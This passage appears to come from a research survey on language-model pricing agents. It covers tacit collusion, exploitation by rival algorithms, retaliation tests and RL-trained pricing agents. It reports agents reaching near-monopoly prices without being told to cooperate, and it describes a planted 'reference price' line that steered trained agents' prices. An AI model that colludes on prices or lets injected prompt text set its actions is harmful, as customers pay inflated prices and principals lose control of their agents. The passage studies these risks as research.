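Bichler and colleagues prove that DBBS does not guarantee low regret, because a sequence of rival prices fixed in advance can make its regret grow in proportion to the number of periods. One of their proofs uses a version of DBBS that explores less and less over time and does not deliberately test higher prices. The rival charges 0.347 for a while and then 0.36 forever. At first, DBBS may settle on 0.334, which is the best response and earns 234. After the rival raises its price, 0.347 would earn 247. But DBBS has no recorded profits at 0.347 and still earns 234 at 0.334, so it may never try another price. It would then earn 13 less than it could in every later period, a shortfall of 13,000 after a thousand periods.

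Exploring more does not solve the problem if the exploration rate stays constant. Against a rival that always charges 0.36, DBBS would still occasionally choose prices below 0.347, which would cost it money each time. Exp3, which always sets 30% of its prices at random, has the same flaw.

DBBS is therefore exploitable in principle, because no theorem limits how much profit it can lose to a well-chosen sequence of rival prices. The proof doesn't show a rival profiting, though. The rival that moves up to 0.36 sells nothing while DBBS charges 0.334, so it gains nothing from DBBS's shortfall. A rival might do better against the distribution agent because that agent keeps the same probabilities for 25 periods. The rival could estimate them from the first few prices and choose the best response for the rest of the block. Nobody has tried this, and the language model might react in ways that DBBS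 does not. The low regret that Park and colleagues mostly found is little reassurance here, since their models saw the loss from every action and the distribution agent sees only the results of prices it tried.

### The single-price agent against faster learners

The single-price agent did face full-information learners. Each row below reports a single run, so another run against the same opponent could have gone differently. The last two columns give average profit as a percentage of the 260 that a monopolist would earn.

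| Opponent | Periods | Agent's share of joint profit | Agent's profit | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 300 | 63% | 20% | 12% |
| PPO | 230 | 66% | 25% | 13% |
| Coin betting | 300 | 29% | 16% | 38% |
| Full-information regret matching | 300 | 75% | 12% | 4% |
| Weighted fictitious play | 100 | 46% | 10% | 11% |
| Win-up-lose-down rule | 100 | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| Undercut-last rule | 86 | 84% | 58% | 11% |

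Coin betting took 71% of joint profit. The agent kept returning to the highest price on the list, apparently to get its rival to follow, but coin betting stayed one or two steps below any high price the agent set. The agent changed its price in 81% of the first 150 periods, and coin betting kept undercutting it. After about 200 periods the agent stopped setting high prices, and both firms' prices fell to about 0.19. Their joint profit fell from 68% of the monopoly level early in the run to 30% at the end.

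The agent had similar trouble against weighted fictitious play. Its price swung between about 0.14 and 0.23, and the learner priced just below it. The agent took 46% of the profit over 100 periods but only about 35% in the last 40, so its overall share might have been lower in a longer run.

The agent took 75% of the profit against full-information regret matching, but it earned most of that at prices between 0.112 and 0.126, where there was hardly any profit to divide. It earned more when it lost to coin betting (16% of monopoly profit) than when it beat regret matching (12%), so a principal who judged it by its share would prefer the worse result. In a market with differentiated products, prices came close to the competitive level in five runs against full-information regret matching, so in this case at least the lack of profit was not an accident of one run.

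Coin betting clearly profited from the agent's habit of returning to high prices, but it is harder to say whether it exploited the agent. The agent earned about 42 per period, three times what it could have expected at competitive prices, and customers paid for both firms' gains. To settle the question, a researcher would have to measure what the agent earns against a rival that ignores the agent's habits. The danger to the principal is clearer later in the run, when the agent had stopped leading prices upwards and its rival had no reason to keep them high.

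### Two predictable rules

The win-up-lose-down rule raises its price by one step after selling anything and lowers it by one step after selling nothing. In period 3 the single-price agent charged the same price as the rule, so each sold 500 units and the rule raised its price by a step. The agent made the same increase, so they tied again and the rule's price rose again. Because the firms set prices simultaneously, the agent had to anticipate each increase rather than copy it. After eighteen steps, both prices reached 0.36 in period 21 and stayed there until the run ended in period 100.

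Each firm then earned 130 per period, but the agent could have averaged 185, or 42% more, by alternately undercutting and matching the rule's price. If it had charged 0.347 while the rule charged 0.36, it would have sold all 1,000 units and earned 247. The rule would then have dropped to 0.347. If the agent had charged 0.347 again, it would have tied and earned 123.5, and the rule would have returned to 0.36. In its notes at high prices, the single-price agent often reasoned that a profitable undercut might lead the rival to cut prices later, and it sometimes rejected the undercut for that reason. This rule would have cut its price by only one small step, which the agent could easily have reversed.

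The agent took more advantage of a rule that always charges one step less than the agent's last price. About every five periods, the agent raised its price to the highest level, then lowered it ahead of the rule. The following cycle is a reconstruction.

| Period of the cycle | Agent's price | Rule's price | Agent earns | Rule earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.243 | 0 | 143 |
| 2 | 0.334 | 0.347 | 234 | 0 |
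| 3 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 208 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.282 | 0.295 | 182 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.256 | 0.269 | 156 | 0 |

The agent gives up one sale in five to raise the rule's next price. In this cycle, the agent earns 60% of monopoly profit and the rule earns 11%, almost exactly what they earned in the actual run. Here the agent exploited the program, much as Larsen and Veiby exploited Timber Hill's market maker by first moving its prices.

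### Anchor-and-harvest pricing

When language model agents with different interfaces competed with each other, Bichler and colleagues often saw a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest. One agent holds a high price (the anchor) or keeps returning to it, while the other charges slightly less and takes the customers (the harvest). At times the first agent briefly undercuts its rival to win back sales, then returns to the high price.

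The clearest case paired the single-price agent with a version of the distribution agent that chose new probabilities every period and could see its rival's price. After about 45 periods of low, unstable prices, both moved to the top of the price list. In the last 100 periods, the single-price agent always charged 0.36. Its rival matched that price two-thirds of the time. The rest of the time, it charged one step less and took the whole market. As a result, the rival earned 66% of the profit.

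Customers paid nearly the monopoly price throughout. The single-price agent still earned about 87 per period, far more than it would have in a price war. It tolerated losing every third sale, and an opponent that had detected this could have tested how many more lost sales it would tolerate.

Whether an agent read summaries or raw histories did not determine which agent took most of the profit. In one run, a single-price agent that read summaries took 86% of the profit when paired with one that read raw histories, with rival prices visible to both. When the same pairing used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning turned on, the agent that read raw histories took 96%. With reasoning turned off, the two agents split the profit evenly at the highest price. Each result comes from a single run, so these results cannot show how often each outcome occurs.

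*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides better-replicated evidence from a market of four firms with differentiated products, in which each combination of models was run 20 times for 200 periods. The models were inexpensive members of the Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families, with little or no reasoning. Gemini's prices were the highest both at the start and after prices settled. Mixed markets that included Gemini had higher profits than would be expected from how their models did in single-model markets. Within those mixed markets, however, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude and then Gemini, because DeepSeek and Claude priced a few cents below Gemini. Once prices had settled, Gemini lowered its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

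GPT earned even less than Gemini, but for a different reason. Its prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Two GPT firms were enough to stop any market from settling.

How much a price leader loses depends on how far the other firms undercut it. In Lee's market, each firm earns 0.20 if all four charge the monopoly price of about 2.05. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the other three earn 0.08 each, about the same as under competition. A leader that never responds to such a cut loses what it could have gained from high prices, but it keeps more if the rival undercuts it by only a few cents.

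### Hiding rival prices and summarizing histories

In the winner-takes-all market, the average price paid was 0.322 when the single-price agent competed with a copy of itself and 0.113 when the distribution agent did. To find out why the prices differed, Bichler and colleagues started with two single-price agents in a market with differentiated products and changed parts of the interface. The table shows averages of five runs, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximizes joint profit.

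| Change to both agents | Price level |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Choose from a list of prices | 1.09 |
| Give probabilities for a list of prices | 1.07 |
| Hide the rival's price | 0.56 |
| Summarize the history | 0.53 |
| Hide the rival's price and summarize the history | 0.31 |
| Hide, summarize and give probabilities | 0.24 |
| Hide, summarize, give probabilities and decide every 50 periods | 0.14 |

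The information agents saw mattered far more than whether they answered with one price or a set of probabilities. Hiding the rival's price alone had inconsistent effects, with results from about 0.25 to 0.93. Summaries lowered the price in every run. Showing less history alone did not help, since agents that chose from a list and saw only the last five periods in raw form reached 1.13.

When the agents saw raw histories and rival prices, between 96% and 99% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how it might respond or how to avoid a price war, compared with 3% to 6% when they saw summaries and no rival prices. The notes may not reflect how the model chose its prices, but they are consistent with the idea that an agent needs to follow its rival's moves for the two to sustain high prices.

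A principal may lose money by hiding information from an agent. The version of the distribution agent that decided every period also played the single-price agent without seeing its prices. It took 71% of joint profit, up from 66% when it could see them. But the average price paid in the last 100 periods fell from 0.356 to 0.26, which is good for customers but reduced the agent's own profit from about 168 per period to 113. The agent could no longer price exactly one step below its rival and had to infer from its own sales how high it could go. These were single runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

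### Where the single-price agent came from

The single-price interface is a close copy of one by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods in a market with differentiated products. Each agent saw the prices, sales and profits of the last 100 periods and its own earlier notes. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

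One reason Fish and colleagues studied language models is that firms may hesitate to use learning algorithms such as Q-learning, which need long and costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit. Language models need no such training for each market, and Fish and colleagues argued that the models also cope well with a wide range of settings. However, their markets contained only language models. The coin-betting run suggests that an agent can avoid the long training period and still be vulnerable to a fast-learning competitor.

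The researchers also tested whether the agents' notes affect prices. They returned to early points in finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent then raised its price by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. An agent's notes can therefore influence its pricing, even if they don't fully explain how it decides.

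Small differences in the instructions also affected prices and profits. One prompt repeated that the agent should protect profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. When both firms used the profitability prompt, they charged more and earned close to monopoly profit. But in 21 runs that paired the two prompts, the agent with the profitability prompt charged more and earned less than its rival. A firm that chose its prompt by testing the agent against a copy of itself would therefore have picked the profitability prompt and earned less than a rival using the other one.

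## Language models against Q-learning and best-response firms

The learning algorithms in the previous section had to learn while they competed. A firm could instead train its pricing program in advance, or give it the demand curve so that it can calculate the best response. In two studies, language models competed against such programs, and prices mostly ended close to the competitive level. Neither study shows a program taking advantage of a language model, though they didn't test for this directly.

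### How a Q-learner prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments with Q-learning firms. The experiments used the two-firm market in which Fish and colleagues later tested GPT-4, with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. Each unit costs 1 to make, customers shift gradually towards the cheaper seller, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. Each program chooses from 15 prices in response to both firms' prices from the previous period, so its Q-table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

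Suppose the program charges price $p$ in situation $s$, earns a profit of $\pi$ and finds itself in situation $s'$. It then changes one entry:

$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\Bigl[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\Bigr]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves, and $\delta$ sets how much the program values later profits. Suppose $\alpha=0.15$ and $\delta=0.95$, both sellers charged 1.60 last period, and the program's entry for charging 1.50 next is 5.00 (the entries here are invented). The program charges 1.50 while its rival stays at 1.60, and earns 0.277. The best entry for the new situation is 4.50, so the entry for charging 1.50 becomes 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.277 + 0.95 × 4.50), or 4.93. Cutting the price earned slightly more than the 0.272 from staying at 1.60, but the entry fell because the next situation looked worse.

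Learning not to undercut in this way takes a long time because each period updates only one entry in a program's Q-table. At mid-range settings, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle. By then their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. In a later test in Tran and Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), Q-learners responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large.

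Calvano and colleagues concluded that trained Q-learners leave "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms". Their evidence is that a trained program typically lost well under 1% by not playing the best response to its training partner. This is weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent it had not trained with. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found that some trained Q-learners keep cooperating profitably with an opponent that plays the best response to them. But two Q-learners that had trained separately could earn less than they would at competitive prices when they played each other without adapting.

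### A language model meets a trained Q-learner

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, put a language model into the same market. The model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before answering. Each period it received its earlier plan and up to 100 rounds of data on its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices. It was also given its cost, but not the demand curve. The prompt instructed it to maximize long-run profit, which made it a "patient" agent.

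The language model's opponent was a Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner until its preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The researchers froze the opponent's Q-table in ten runs and let it keep learning in ten others. Each run lasted 1,000 periods.

Two patient language models settled at 1.80, 22% above the competitive price, after about 195 periods. The language model and the Q-learner never settled. Their final prices were 2% above the competitive level with the frozen table and 8% above it with the adaptive one. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers used the lower of the two final prices for runs that never settled.

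In the frozen runs, the language model held its price at 1.59 and explained that a steady price would encourage cooperation. The Q-learner kept switching between prices. After it priced at 1.51, the model cut its own price to match. With the adaptive Q-learner, the model again tried a steady price (1.55) and again turned to undercutting when this did not bring cooperation.

Keppo and colleagues attribute this to incompatible algorithms, since a Q-learner cannot interpret a steady price as an invitation. But Luo and colleagues' result suggests that any unfamiliar partner might have caused the same problem. The experiment did not include a control that paired separately trained Q-learners. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Q-learners with new partners took about 40,000 rounds to return to high prices, forty times the length of these runs.

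I also doubt that this Q-learner was trained properly. With the exploration setting that Keppo and colleagues report, it would have tried a random price only about 250 times during training. Even the least exploratory programs in Calvano and colleagues' study did so about 50,000 times, which the researchers considered barely enough.

### What each side earned

Keppo and colleagues don't report each side's profits, but their demand formula gives the profits at any pair of prices. The table shows these profits for prices they quote, scaled so that each firm would earn 100 at competitive prices. The prices in every row but the first come from single runs, and those in the two Q-learner rows are from particular moments in a run.

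| First agent and its price | Rival and its price | First agent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient model, 1.80 | Patient model, 1.80 | 146 | 146 |
| Patient model, 1.65 | Impatient model, 1.60 | 118 | 134 |
| Model that sees only its own data, 1.60 | Model that also sees rival prices, 1.55 | 111 | 124 |
| Patient model before its cut, 1.59 | Frozen Q-learner, 1.51 | 103 | 123 |
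| Patient model after its cut, 1.51 | Frozen Q-learner, 1.51 | 107 | 107 |

The Q-learner earned more than the language model while the model kept its price high, but even then the model earned slightly more than it would have under competition. Its principal lost the chance to earn 146 with a cooperative partner, but the study does not establish that the Q-learner exploited the model. The Q-learner's table was frozen after training with another Q-learner, so it could not have adapted to the language model's habits.

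The second row shows the closest equivalent to a best-response firm in this study, a language model told to consider only the current period. It priced a little below its patient rival and earned more.

The third row comes from an experiment in which one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other could not. Across ten runs, the average price was 7% above the competitive level. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the less informed agent held its price at 1.60. The better-informed agent tried 1.65, but its rival did not respond. It later settled at 1.55, writing that a slightly lower price would win customers from such a steady rival.

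Keppo and colleagues describe this as exploiting an advantage in data. The undercutting did hurt the less informed agent, which would have earned 122 if its rival had matched 1.60. But the rival gained very little, earning 124 by undercutting when it would have earned 122 by matching. The less informed agent would have earned only 94 if the rival had ignored its habit and charged the competitive price, so it was better off with a rival that watched it, much like the price leaders in Lee's markets.

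### An instruction not to collude

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the experiments between language models with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, in five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31, or 57% above the competitive price. This is so far above the monopoly price that many customers buy nothing, and each firm would earn about 107 by the demand formula, hardly more than under competition. When only one agent could see its rival's prices, the average price fell to 2.09, at which each firm would earn about 143.

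The researchers then told the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Two patient agents now charged about 1.04, which is 29% below the competitive price and barely above cost. Each firm would earn about 10 at this price, so an instruction meant to keep the principals out of legal trouble would have cost them nine-tenths of the profit they would earn at the competitive price. If only one firm gave this instruction, it might do little better. Charging 1.04 against a rival's 1.80, it would serve 93% of the market but earn only 18.

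The agents may have aimed for cost as their best guess at the competitive price. The prompt states the cost, but the competitive price depends on a demand curve they could not see. Even without the instruction, two impatient GPT-5-mini agents ended up at almost the same price. With unequal information, agents that had the instruction charged 1.44, only 2% below the competitive price, so the instruction's effect depends on the rest of the set-up.

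The effect of prohibiting collusion may also depend on the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a prohibition in the prompt in markets where firms chose quantities and could collude by dividing the products between them. The prohibition made only small and inconsistent differences, and GPT-5 Mini's average collusion was higher with it than without it. A principal should therefore check what an agent earns after such an instruction, as well as whether it obeys.

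### Quantity competition with a best-response firm

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and total production determines one price for everyone. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested older OpenAI models in such a market between August 2024 and March 2025. Firms in this market could also invest in lowering their costs, up to a limit. Investing the maximum was nearly always best, and the models mostly invested close to that amount.

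With two firms, customers spend 300 in total whatever the price, so the price is 300 divided by total production. In equilibrium, each firm makes 150 units and invests 15, which lowers its unit cost to 0.5. The price is 1 and each firm makes a profit of 60.

One type of opponent always produced the equilibrium quantity. GPT-4 reached the optimal decisions against it in all three runs, after 30 periods on average. GPT-4o did so in two of three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one.

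The other type was a best-response firm, which chose its best response to the language model's production in the previous period. Over the last 100 of 300 periods, average prices were 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 in GPT-4's three runs, and 0.85, 1.01 and 0.97 in GPT-4o's.

The demand formula gives the following results if the language model holds its production steady and both firms invest the maximum.

| Model's production | Best reply | Price | Model's profit | Best-response firm's profit |
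|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 145 | 1.22 | 57 | 90 |
| 150 | 150 | 1.00 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 | 146 | 0.87 | 58 | 39 |

A language model that restricts production to raise prices mostly enriches its rival. Each firm would earn 85 if both made 100 units, but the best-response firm never cooperates. The model can earn at most 60 with any steady quantity, so overproducing can't increase its profit and can only hurt its rival. This probably happened in GPT-4o's run with a price of 0.85, where the "worse" model would have taken about 60% of the joint profit against a program that optimized perfectly.

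GPT-4's success is less impressive because its prompt contained the equilibrium values. The prompt listed each agent's previous choices as producing 150 units at a price of 1, with the maximum investment, so an agent could have found the right answer by repeating them. Still, the agents did not simply copy these numbers, because two GPT-4 agents facing each other produced much less and pushed average prices 10% to over 80% above the competitive level.

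### A few large optimizers in a bigger market

Deshpande and Jacobson then built a market of five firms with equilibrium shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. When GPT-4 ran all five, average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four larger firms held back production, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium quantity and sometimes earned over twice its competitive profit.

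The researchers next replaced the largest firm with a best-response program, and then the two largest. Prices fell with one program and came very close to the competitive level with two. The remaining language models moved towards their equilibrium quantities, and their profits fell towards competitive levels. Prices behaved similarly in a market with six firms. They were up to 15% above the competitive level with only language models, within 5% of it with one best-response firm, and at about that level with two.

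Deshpande and Jacobson propose this as a form of regulation, since it would require rules for only a few large firms. A small firm that uses a language model may lose the profits it earned while competing with other language models when a large competitor changes its software. The small firm would not have been exploited, and its own agent might be working exactly as before.

### Why the two studies read so differently

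Both studies found prices near the competitive level when a language model faced an optimizing program. Keppo and colleagues describe this as a breakdown of cooperation, while Deshpande and Jacobson describe it as skilled play by GPT-4. Each description fits the market in that study fairly well.

In the quantity market, the best production level stays between 145 and 150 units as the rival's production ranges from 100 to 200, so an agent can find it by trial and error even if it misjudges its rival. In the pricing market, the best price falls when the rival's price falls, so it keeps changing when the rival is a Q-learner that keeps changing its own price. A best-response firm is also much easier to predict than a Q-learner whose table reflects its experience with a different partner.

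The choice of language model could also matter, but nobody tested GPT-4 against the Q-learner or the DeepSeek model against the best-response firm. The newer GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4, so a more recent model would not necessarily have done better.

Neither study gave an optimizer much chance to learn a language model's weaknesses. The best-response firm looked back only one period, and the adaptive Q-learner had only 1,000 periods. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, 20 runs of that length took 520 hours of computing. At that speed, the 850,000 periods that Q-learners typically need would take about two and a half years. A firm that wanted to exploit a language model's weaknesses would do better to train its program against a faster imitation, such as the surrogate that Bichler and colleagues built, and then use it against the real agent.

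## Whether language model agents answer a rival that takes advantage of them

A rival has reason to keep undercutting an agent that doesn't lower its price in response. In Lee's four-firm markets, the Gemini and Claude agents lowered their prices after about half of all new undercuts in the first 30 periods, but later Gemini did so only 22% of the time and Claude 18%.

Records of ordinary play often can't show how an agent would react to a rival's price cut. If two agents charge the same price for a hundred periods, neither has a price cut to react to. Tran and Yu therefore forced one firm to cut its price and observed how the other responded.

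### A forced cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu used the two-firm market in which others had tested Q-learning. Its competitive price is about 1.47 and its monopoly price is about 1.92. They let two agents compete, then copied the whole market, including each agent's history and notes. In the copy, they lowered one firm's price for a single period, whatever its agent had decided. They then ran both versions for several more periods and compared the other firm's prices.

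Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the researchers force one of them down to 1.63 in the copy. If the other firm charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the same period of the original, it has followed the whole cut. If it charges 1.81 in both, it has not reacted.

Under the demand formula, whether a price cut is profitable depends on how the other firm responds. On a scale where each firm earns 100 per period at competitive prices, both earn 147 when they charge 1.81. If one firm cuts its price to 1.63, its profit rises to 165 and the other's falls to 103. If the other firm ignores the cut, the first has gained 18 and can do the same again. If the other firm drops to 1.63 just as the first returns to 1.81, the first firm earns 103, which is 44 less than it earned before the cut, and it has a net loss of 26 over the two periods.

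A firm may match part of a rival's price cut without trying to punish the rival. In this example, a firm that maximized only its current profit would charge about 1.62 when its rival charged 1.81, and about 1.54 when its rival charged 1.63. It would match 43% of the cut simply because its most profitable price had changed. Tran and Yu count a reaction as punishment only if it is clearly larger than this and the cut is not clearly profitable.

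They also tested agents whose instructions said that only the current period mattered, since such an agent has no reason to deter a rival. Without that instruction, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, responded to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price 51% as much, more than a firm maximizing current profit would have. With the instruction, it still lowered its price 48% as much, so its reaction was probably not retaliation.

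Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the two versions of the market could differ even without a cut. To limit this, the researchers gave both versions the same random seeds. With no cut, models run on the researchers' own computers gave matching answers in the two versions 94% to 98% of the time. Models reached through OpenAI's service did so only 23% to 45% of the time, which makes their results noisier.

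### Q-learners punish a single cut

The Q-learning firms passed this test, since their response was 1.3 times the size of the rival's price cut, which made the cut unprofitable. But they reacted in much the same way when a rival raised its price, which is odd if the response is supposed to punish cheating.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of the pairs. The researchers then stopped the programs from learning and calculated the most profitable long-run plan against each one. This plan would have raised the other firm's profit by an average of 17.5%, or 10.4% in five pairs with more thorough training. The loss of well under 1% that Calvano and colleagues reported seems to cover only a single price change, after which the program returns to its usual rule.

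A rival with a copy of a Q-learner's table could therefore do much better than one that tries a single cut. But the 17.5% is the planner's gain, and some of it might come from customers instead of the other firm.

Other learning programs also vary in how well they defend high prices. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), simulated power producers retaliated in two of three scenarios, and in the third the producer that stopped cooperating kept its gain. In some simulations in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), rivals retaliated too weakly to make a price cut unprofitable.

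### Training against different rivals

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices. Most experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards. Before training, it charged far more than a monopolist would and earned 13% of the competitive profit. The researchers trained separate versions against different opponents, then tested each version against a copy of itself.

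The table shows the first training run with each opponent. Profits use the same scale as before, and the last column covers nine periods. A firm maximizing current profit would have followed 36% to 41% of the cut.

| Opponent during training | Price against a copy | Profit per period | Share of a 10% cut followed | Gain to the firm that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 105 | 0% | −8 |
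| A tit-for-tat rival | 2.00 | 150 | 0% | +39 |
| A cheating rival | 2.00 | 149 | 100% | −18 |

The version trained against copies of itself had learned to add 0.50 to its cost, whatever its rival did. This did little harm, because the resulting price was close to the competitive one and a rival could gain nothing by undercutting it. But when the researchers multiplied every amount in the market by ten, as if the currency had changed, the agent still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73. Its profit fell to 11% of the competitive level.

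The tit-for-tat rival charged what the agent had charged in the previous period. Undercutting this rival wins extra customers for one period, after which the rival charges the lower price too. The agent learned to charge 2.00, twice its cost and slightly above the monopoly price. Since a tit-for-tat rival never cuts first, the agent never had to deal with an undercut during training, and it did not respond to the one in the test. The same thing happened in all three training runs.

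Tran and Yu describe this agent as deterred. It keeps its price high because its training rival would have responded to a cut, but it does nothing to stop others from cutting. Under the demand formula, a rival that charged about 1.69 would earn 196 per period, while an agent that stayed at 2.00 would earn 82, which is less than it would earn under competition. The researchers tested only one-period cuts, so the agent might eventually have reacted to a rival that kept its price low.

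### Learning to match a cheat

The cheating rival normally charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. An agent could stop the cheating for ten periods by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 0.10 less than both the competitive price and the rival's latest reduced price. The price war cost about a quarter of one period's competitive profit but would still have earned the agent about 5% more over a 16-period session than its best alternatives.

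None of the nine training runs produced an agent that used price wars. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that a model tries, and in each run the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat. It learned to match the rival's last price instead. Matching was better than ignoring the cheats, but the rival still cheated about seven times per session.

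Against copies of themselves, the agents from seven of the nine runs held high prices and matched a 10% cut in full. The cut lost money in four of these seven runs, though only narrowly in two of them. It was still profitable in the other three because the copies then took turns charging the lower price, so the firm that had cut first was cheaper every other period. The agents from the remaining two runs pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the true share of runs in which a cut would lose money could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

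Even the successful agents did not deter small price cuts by a rival. A cut of 5% or less was generally profitable, partly because the agents' price of 2.00 was above the monopoly price and a small cut moved the rival's price toward it, but a 20% cut lost money.

These agents may have been copying a number more than defending a price. In the two runs where the researchers tested a price rise, the agents matched it as fully as a cut. In another test, the researchers added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained agents. Sixteen of them opened at exactly 1.34 at least 97% of the time, and none did so without the line. A rival that could get a number into such an agent's prompt might be able to set the agent's price.

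To test whether the model could learn to start price wars, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of its responses to cheating with a price war during training. The model then learned to start them on its own. In the first of four runs, the rival cheated 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8, and the agent's profit rose from 130 to 140. But in three of the four runs, the agents started wars only in situations like those they had met in training, such as early in a session. Later in the session, once they had settled at a price of 2.00, they responded to a 10% cut only by matching it once, and the rival profited from the cut.

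### Equal profits can hide different risks

The researchers also put the deterred agent and the matching agent in the same market. Both charged 2.00, so both earned the same profit. When the researchers forced the matching agent to cut its price, it gained 40 over nine periods because the deterred agent did not respond. When the deterred agent made the same cut, it lost 49.

Neither principal could have detected this difference from earlier prices or profits. An agent may earn well for months only because no rival has tried to undercut it. A firm that tests its agent against a copy of that agent is especially likely to miss the problem, because two agents that are deterred from undercutting never test how the other would respond to it.

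Lower profits are not always a better sign than higher ones. A rival could gain nothing by undercutting the habitual agent, but that agent earned far less than the deterred one, and its principal would have preferred the deterred agent's results for as long as the rival cooperated.

### Traders who cannot see each other

Tran and Yu ran similar tests in a trading market. In each period, two informed traders privately learn what an asset is worth and place orders, while other traders place random ones. The price moves with the total of all orders, so when one informed trader buys more, the other pays a higher price. The two earn the most together if each trades about a quarter less than in equilibrium, which raises each trader's profit by an eighth. But either could then gain at the other's expense by trading more.

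The Q-learning traders in this market traded cautiously, but they did not punish a trader that placed a larger order. That trader gained 23% of one period's equilibrium profit by doing so. The Q-learning traders were cautious because the random orders had made some large orders look unprofitable, and they had stopped trying those.

Language model traders also didn't punish a rival that took advantage of them, unless the prompt told them to. Only two of 140 tests found a significant reaction, about as many as chance would produce. This is limited evidence that the traders can be exploited, because most of the prompted ones earned no more than the equilibrium profit and so had no joint gain to protect. In most of the tests they also saw only the total of all orders, which made a rival's larger order hard to distinguish from random trading. Even a model instructed to punish barely reacted under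 those conditions.

### What prompted models wrote and what they did

Most principals will prompt a general-purpose model instead of training one on a pricing game. Tran and Yu tested nine prompted models in the pricing market, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a high reasoning setting, punished a rival's price cut. When the rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, while a firm maximizing current profit would have matched only 37% of it.

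In one session, two GPT-5.2 agents had settled at a price of 1.81, and one had written in its notes that it aimed to preserve that price. The researchers forced six price cuts from that level, and the other firm matched every one. After five of the six cuts, both firms were back at their old prices a period later. When the researchers kept the same history and notes but changed the objective to current profit only, GPT-5.2 followed just 40% of the cut, even though its notes still contained a rule to match. The rule evidently affected its prices only when future profits counted.

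GPT-5.2 was less successful at keeping prices high. Prices settled between the competitive and monopoly levels, with high profits for both firms, in only two of its eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Across all eight sessions, the estimated loss from a 10% price cut was also too uncertain to rule out a small gain. The evidence that GPT-5.2 punishes price cuts is therefore the size of its reaction. The model dates from December 2025, and the pricing tests included no leading model from Anthropic or Google.

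Qwen3-8B was much easier to undercut. Its average price was about 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and when the rival cut to its most profitable price, Qwen3-8B lowered its own price by only 9% as much. That one cut raised the rival's total profit over seven periods by nearly four times what a firm earns in one period of competition. Part of the gain probably came from customers who had been buying nothing at the higher price.

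The models' written responses were a poor guide to which models would retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. The open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses, but none punished a price cut. Qwen3-32B almost never mentioned either, yet it followed price cuts more closely than the other open-weight models given the same prompt.

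The DeepSeek agents in Lee's markets mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes, twice as often as the Gemini agents. But once prices had settled, the DeepSeek agents cut their price after only 31% of new undercuts, not much more often than the Gemini agents, which did so after 22%.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) found that the prompt affected both what DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote and how it priced. Its plans mostly treated price wars as something to avoid under one prompt, but more often proposed an aggressive response under another, where the agents' prices also followed their rivals' more closely. The closer match in prices comes from ordinary play, though, where prices can move together without retaliation. In Tran and Yu's tests, a model told to consider only current profit showed twice as strong a link between its price and its rival's last price as Fish and colleagues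 had found for GPT-4.

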